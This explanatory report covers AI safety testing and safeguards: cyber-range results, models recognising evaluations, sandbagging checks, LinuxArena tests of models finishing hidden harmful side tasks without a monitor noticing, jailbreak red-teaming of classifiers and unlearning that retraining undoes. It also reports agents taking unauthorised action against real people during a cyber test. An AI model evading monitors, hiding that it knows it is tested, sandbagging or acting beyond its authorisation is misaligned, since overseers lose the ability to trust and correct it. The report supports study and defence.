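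Each model started on an attacker's computer that was connected to the network but had no account there. It had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator of the research department's Windows systems. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models got this goal and no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, all behavior that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

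GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on the Zero Energy network is probably above 78%. A model with success rate $p$ would succeed in all twelve runs with probability $p^{12}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is under about 0.78.

The result also depended on a high limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. In April, AISI had stopped some runs on an easier network at 10 million. With that lower limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed on Zero Energy every time and looked no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

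Real attackers would face obstacles that Zero Energy lacked. It had automated security software, but Zorz notes that no person or AI was responding to intrusions. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, though old equipment might make a real network easier to attack. A mistake in the router settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking in through the outer servers. These weaknesses make the newer models' success weaker evidence that they could break into a real company's network, but they don't explain why those models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

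Other tests show that GPT-6 Astra can't break into everything. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave the model a set of challenges on real software and hardware. It solved 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category. Zero Energy could understate the danger in some situations, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker and expects that human guidance, better tools or a larger budget could improve the results.

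The biggest gap is the lack of a second test with the safeguards on. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results don't apply where they are on, as in public use. The test is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and AISI considers it consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, but it can't show whether a customer could use that capability. Gray Swan's figure for how often GPT-6.2 Astra helps with chemical weapons can't replace the missing test, because a model's safeguards can be much stronger in one subject than in another.

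### When a model recognises the test

Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a capable model may work out that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and looked at what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

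In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Awareness does not simply rise with capability, as Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same month, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

Anthropic checks for unspoken awareness of being tested with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It applied the tool to a simulated conversation in which a user had become heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1 over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting a therapist and people in the user's life. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but the translated text described the conversation as artificial and under evaluation. Testers who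 saw only the good behaviour could not be sure that the model would treat a real user the same way.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In other conversations, Mythos 5.1 seemed to think that the setting was fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, yet it complied. If it complied because nobody could get hurt, the test overstates its willingness to do harm. But that explanation is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell a fake setting from a real one. Anthropic has added scenarios to its audit that check whether a model takes dangerous actions after deciding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 took such actions significantly less often than Mythos 5. The findings from the translation tool don't show how often any behaviour occurs, because Anthropic applied the tool to conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly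 from an early version of the model.

A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another model read 500 records of the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 taking weapons tests and 300 records of Mythos 5.1 taking cyber tests. No record scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. Finding no cases in 300 suggests a true rate below about 1%, but only for sandbagging that a reader could spot. A model that gave a plausible wrong answer without mentioning its reasons might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic describes the check as lightweight.

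### Better behaviour and greater risk

Even an accurate measurement of behaviour doesn't show how much risk a model poses. The expected harm from one task is roughly

$$R = p \times h$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model misbehaves and $h$ is the average damage when it does. Suppose that an older model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and does $100 of damage each time, while a newer one misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and does $10,000 of damage. The newer model is ten times better behaved, but its expected damage is $1 per task, compared with 10 cents for the older one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $h$ for a catastrophe.

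Anthropic made this kind of argument about Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026 as its most capable model. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic calling it the "best-aligned" model the company had released "by a significant margin". By alignment, Anthropic means roughly how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The company also thought the model probably posed more alignment-related risk than any other it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions it misbehaves.

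In its automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour, about as much as Opus 4.8. But Mythos 5 was ten times as successful at building attacks on Firefox. Comparing the two models by their behaviour scores alone would have missed the main difference in the harm they could do.

A safeguard can lower a product's behaviour score while making it less dangerous. Anthropic ran its audit on the whole Fable 5.1 product, including the fallback to older models. Those models are somewhat less aligned, so the product scored slightly worse on several measures of behaviour. But the older models are also less useful to someone who wants to misuse them.

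Test results also depend on the strength of the monitoring. LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests, measures how often a model completes a harmful side task without another model detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against a weaker monitor. These results help Anthropic with the practical question of whether its current monitoring is keeping up with its current model. They don't show which model is better at avoiding detection, because both the model and the monitor changed.

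Events outside the formal tests can also change a developer's view of the risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited reports of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". AISI has disclosed one such incident, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

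### Whether safety is a property of the model

Testing a model may be the wrong way to judge safety if the damage a model does depends on monitoring, defenders and the tools people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, in most cases, the question of whether a model is safe has no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use it.

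Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might say that a project is due and ask the recipient to click for details. An honest colleague could send the same message, because the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any email of this kind, including those that marketers need.

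They make a similar argument about biology. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse nearly all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. None of these people needs a jailbreak, because each request is acceptable by itself. A perfect score on a post-mitigation test would therefore not rule out misuse.

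Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think monitoring accounts is easier than judging single requests, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and may know about an actual attack. They allow exceptions, such as training models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They still see some use in testing models.

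Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Developers have to work out which is best in each case, and in his view blanket statements that exclude either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of this by allowing exceptions.

Zero Energy supports a stronger version of the reply. AISI gave three models the same goal on the same network, and two broke in while the third never did. Because the setting was the same, the difference came from the models. Safety can therefore depend heavily on the model even if it also depends on context. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a better-defended network might have stopped all three, and AISI's test can't rule that out.

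Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's factual premises also need checking again. In 2024, they cited research they had done with others, which found that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws compared with existing tools. That comparison predates models that can build working attacks on a browser nearly every time. On biology, they stressed that information is easy to find and that the practical steps are the hard part. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement doesn't settle how much the model would help in a real laboratory, but it concerns the practical steps that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

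Their argument is more persuasive as a point about what the paired tests cannot establish. The tests measure a model with the safeguards off and a product with them on, but they don't measure the hospital or bank that an attacker might choose. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this "upstream" work on models with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe on particular roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather.

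Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended using tests of dangerous capability mainly to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do, because, they wrote, someone can always misuse a model. The Zero Energy results served this purpose. After AISI published them, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks.

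## Blocking dangerous uses with classifiers while keeping useful ones

Anthropic left Fable 5's hacking skills in the weights and relied mainly on safety classifiers to keep customers from misusing those skills. The classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, and Anthropic had to choose which kind of mistake it preferred. If a classifier made neither mistake, engineers could fully separate safety from capability.

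### From request to fallback

A probe screens every exchange with Fable 5 using a simple calculation on the model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes and generates text. Because the model already computes these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model evaluates it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on automatically generated attacks. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

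The two-stage design comes from Anthropic's work on preventing help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that only passes exchanges on for a closer look, since each takes a little computation and the customer never notices. In the final system, the first-stage probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University explainer *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. The whole system blocked only 0.05%.

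A task can run for many turns before a classifier blocks it. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the test of attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

When Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request in Anthropic's apps, a label identifies it as the model that responded, according to help text quoted by Constellation Research. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 can opt in to having Anthropic's servers pass blocked requests to another model. Falling back to another model makes a wrong block less disruptive for the customer, so Anthropic could accept more wrong blocks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that under 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

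### Four categories and a safety margin

After Fable 5 returned to sale in July, Anthropic published the four categories of request that it trains the cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water supply | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its defences; turning a flaw into a working attack | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
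| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw; searching logs for signs of an intrusion | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The categories depend on whether a task helps attackers or defenders more, which isn't always obvious from how the task sounds. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign. Anthropic prohibits help with evading antivirus software, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly do this too.

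High-risk searches for flaws are especially hard to tell from low-risk ones, because a request doesn't show whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. The distinction also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic therefore has to know what its own and its competitors' models can do before it can specify what this safeguard should block.

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous an exchange looks, and Anthropic sets the score above which an exchange is blocked. Lowering that threshold widens the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

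A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes requests look slightly safer than they are may get a borderline request through, but plainly dangerous requests are still blocked because they stay well over the threshold. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor in this sense, including the one from Amazon that led to the export controls.

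### What a wider margin costs

Suppose customers send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 2% | 5% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 999 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 49,950 |

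Widening the margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each extra harmful request stopped. The ratio is so high because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Even with the narrow margin, only about one blocked request in 21 is harmful.

Whether the wider margin is worth it depends on how much harm those nine requests could cause, so Anthropic can't choose a sensible threshold without an estimate of the model's capability. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

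The catch rate for single requests also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who resends a failed prompt will usually fail again, while one who learns from each failure may have a better than 1% chance on later attempts. Anthropic could also suspend the account after ten attempts, which would reduce the chance of a success to about 10%. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

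The same arithmetic favours the defender when an attack takes many steps. If it needs 20 exchanges and each has a 90% chance of escaping notice, the attacker has a 12% chance of finishing undetected. This may partly explain why the UK AI Security Institute's testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions within hours but could not reliably get a complete attack from it.

### Why it matters who is asking

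A better classifier can't fix the mistakes that come from missing information. The dental programmer and the thief, for instance, could send identical requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives similar examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner could ask for help with the venom in the same words. Requiring users to explain their purpose in the prompt would do little to prevent this, since a poisoner can copy a pharmacologist's explanation.

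A whole conversation gives a classifier more evidence than a single request does. 10a Labs, one of the firms that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and, once enough pieces of the work had appeared, to its overall pattern. But the record of a break-in can look the same whether or not the network's owner authorized it.

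Anthropic therefore also checks users' identities outside the conversation. Besides the programme for security professionals, it has one for life scientists, which offers Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards but all other safeguards in place.

Another approach is to restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is highest when a user has direct access to the model, and much lower when the user can only receive a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review, now runs on Mythos 5.1. Restricting outputs reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because attackers can sometimes use a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

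### Published results on robustness and false refusals

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons of mass destruction now let through fewer dangerous requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation, trained on examples generated from a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what to allow. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests and using 23.7% more compute. The second generation, published in January 2026, reduced these last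 two figures to 0.05% and about 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs in turn. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability each time a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
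| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two such classifiers, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The biggest change was to classify requests and answers together. Attackers had evaded the earlier classifiers, which checked them separately, by scattering a harmful request through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words that couldn't be understood without the question.

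The evidence for the later improvements is weaker because the counts are small. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

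Cyber misuse is harder for Fable 5's classifiers to block, because they have to cover agents that may work for hours. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and let it take up to 400 turns per task, backtracking whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Anthropic doesn't consider that 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

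Human testers had mixed results. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Opus 4.8 behind nearly the same safeguards. It spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version, then got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. This fits Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would hold up for several days against top experts.

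False refusals are harder to assess. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, used without a system prompt, refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. But security researchers complained that simple code analysis kept triggering the filters, according to the Developpez.com article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

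These accounts can both be right. Anthropic's test requests covered 16 policy areas, so few of them may have fallen where the margin is widest. Requests that fell back to Opus 4.8 and got an answer also may not have counted as refusals. The published figures use different units too, since the weapons classifiers' 0.05% is a share of requests and Fable 5's "less than 5%" is a share of sessions. If every session had 100 requests and each had a 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 5% of sessions would have at least one blocked request.

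Monitoring can tolerate more false alarms than blocking, because no customer loses an answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for possible misuse after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would catch 780 of them at those rates and raise about 10,000 false alarms. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both miss. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

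### How Anthropic narrowed the margin

When Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, it had an extra classifier that blocked the technique Amazon had reported but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. In *Fable is Back*, posted that day on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto wondered whether usable AI was now capped at the level of Opus 4.8, since anything more advanced would fall back to that model. He doubted that the public would ever see an uncapped model again.

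Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Weeks later, in August, it consulted experts, rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret a patient's lab results, for example, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which was by then Opus 5.

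The cyber safeguards followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code, than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards Anthropic described as equally strong.

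Not all of these percentages reflect better classifiers. Anthropic also describes the September change as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from its decision to allow searches for software flaws. Shortening the list of things to block would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate. To show that a classifier has become more precise, Anthropic would have to report its false-positive and false-negative rates before and after the change, under the same rules.

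The cap that Alberto feared exists in the subjects that Anthropic still blocks. Elsewhere, the safeguards have lowered performance only modestly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, even though they sent some of the work to older models. The gap of about five points is a rough measure of the safeguards' effect on this kind of work. Fable 5.1 still did better than Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

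### The hidden limit on AI research

Users could see when the cyber and biology safeguards had intervened, but at launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard that was hidden from them. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse.

The original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed three methods for applying the limit: changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, and retraining a small number of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude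 to develop competing models.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to tools for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

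Lambert and Ball objected at least partly to the restriction being secret, while Howard's and Neyshabur's arguments apply equally to a visible one. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, called the restriction legitimate, even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive, but called concealing it a serious mistake.

The secrecy also made it harder to tell safety and capability apart. An outside evaluator who got poor answers from Fable 5 on AI research would not have known whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had suppressed it. Customers affected by mistake would have had no reason to complain or switch to another model, so Anthropic would have missed an important source of information about its errors. The drawback of a visible block is that it shows people which requests to disguise.

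Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The revised system card, dated 11 June, describes a classifier that sends these requests to an Opus model, with the same notice as for cybersecurity requests. But Anthropic kept the restriction, so the change did not address Howard's objection.

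## Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself

A classifier leaves the dangerous ability in the weights, so anyone who gets hold of the weights can run the model without the classifier. Developers can instead try to build a model that lacks the ability. A thief would then gain less from stealing the model, and a jailbreak could not restore the ability. But honest users lose the ability too, including those the developer would have trusted with it.

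One way to remove a dangerous ability from a model is to filter the relevant text out of its training data. Another is unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose something it has learned. Researchers judge both methods by how much they harm the model's other abilities and how much retraining it takes to restore the dangerous one.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. They used the biology part of the WMDP benchmark as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

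The researchers started with 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and had a language model list the key terms. A program then searched the training data for those terms. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked such documents in the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Running this classifier took under 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, and another on the unfiltered data for comparison.

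When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. They showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. But the unfiltered model didn't know much dangerous biology either. The researchers trained it only until it scored about 50% on the public version of the test. Always picking the longest answer on that version scores 46%. For their own comparisons, the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

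Researchers then tried to restore the dangerous biology knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of dual-use biology text. Models whose original training data had been filtered to exclude that knowledge resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best unlearning methods.

Those 305 million tokens are still only about 0.055% of the 550 billion that each model was originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting the text to be harder than the training, since making the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take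 to assemble text that is actually dangerous, or how well training on it would work.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information they had never learned. They did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an AI agent with a search engine might get around the filter. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. That is less convincing when the person can find a paper but can't understand it. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this weakness in the filter, by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for users it trusts.

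### Later filtering experiments

Removing a whole document from the training data because of one paragraph wastes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine while keeping biology in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They could still train it to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise it.

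Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, tested filtering on protein language models, which predict sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about the same on others. Training the largest one on the missing proteins restored its performance and cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

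It is hard to say how well filtering works in commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful content but gave no precise details of what they had removed or whether it had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and explicit material, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering promising but notes that on large datasets it is expensive, makes errors and can lower data quality.

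### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is much cheaper than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), needs a sample of text on the unwanted subject, $x_f$, and a sample of other text, $x_r$. It adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

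Here $h$ is the model's internal activity as it reads a text, $h_0$ is the original model's activity, $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push the activity in that direction. The first term scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted subject. The second term keeps its processing of everything else close to the original, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared RMU with filtering on models of about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. It also tested its own method, which filters the data and, once every 50 training steps, trains the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In the table, a larger increase in error means that the model knows less than an unfiltered one. The last column gives the amount of medical text each model had to be trained on before it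 could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Increase in error, medicine | Increase in error, biology | Retraining needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2,090,000 |

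Before retraining, the model treated with RMU seemed to have the least medical knowledge, but it caught up after retraining on about as much text as a long novel. The model whose medical knowledge was suppressed during training needed nearly fourteen times as much text to catch up, and its knowledge of biology was damaged less. But even that amount, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the text used in its original training. Some of the quick recovery may also come from learning how medical papers are written, because the measure is how well the model predicts their text.

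Larger models have shown the same weakness. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard unlearning method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the WMDP biology questions to 26%, about what guessing would give. After retraining on 60 examples, the model scored 63%. Sixty examples are too few to teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning. With a newer method designed to resist retraining, the score after the same attack was 36%. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and none prevented recovery once the attackers had tried enough settings.

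*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the model learning to suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it. Further training can then remove the suppression, even if nobody intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues treated a model with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that also scrambles the model's internal activity, and then trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training. A company that adapted an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore bring back the dangerous knowledge by accident.

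Unlike filtering, circuit breaking kept models from using dangerous information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues combined the two methods. The combination resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but no model withstood being retrained and then asked questions with the relevant passage included in the prompt.

Maiwald and colleagues also describe a method that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. If this worked on frontier models, Anthropic could sell a pair of models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 whose weights actually differ. The largest such experiment that Maiwald and colleagues mention used a model with 5 billion parameters.

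### Biology compared with hacking

Filtering works only if a program can recognise the text that teaches the ability. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents. They doubt it suits tendencies such as toxicity, where it has had mixed results.

Hacking ability seems harder to remove from a model than biological knowledge because so much of it is ordinary programming knowledge. A programmer has to know how insecure login pages fail in order to write a secure one. A model that had never read about such failures would be less useful to attackers, but it would also write worse code for legitimate users.

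Some evidence for this comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), in which OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges. The model improved only slightly, and most of its remaining failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on good ideas too early. Better general training would fix those problems and so also make the model better at hacking.

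Test scores also suggest that the ability to build cyberattacks is linked to ordinary programming ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored four models on building attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine and on rewriting software tools in another programming language. The models finished in the same order on both tests. This is weak evidence, since there were only four models and the better ones may simply be better at most things.

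Some knowledge about hacking can be suppressed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected the internal activity of Zephyr-7B as it ran, and the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one point. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the model became worse at writing attacks, or at writing programs in general.

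Biology is also harder to separate than the contrast suggests. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. Halving the text is much milder than removing nearly all of it, but the result suggests that a light filter may have no measurable effect. Even the strict filters on the protein models had uneven effects. Most of the loss in performance was on retroviruses. For the family that includes influenza, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as before.

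Whether a dangerous ability can be removed probably depends more on whether it consists of facts or skills than on whether it belongs to biology or computing. Filtering training data might make a model ignorant of particular pathogens, but it is unlikely to make a good programming model bad at hacking. Someone making a biological weapon would need more than facts about pathogens. They would also need to work out why an experiment had failed, which takes reasoning that a developer would not want to remove.

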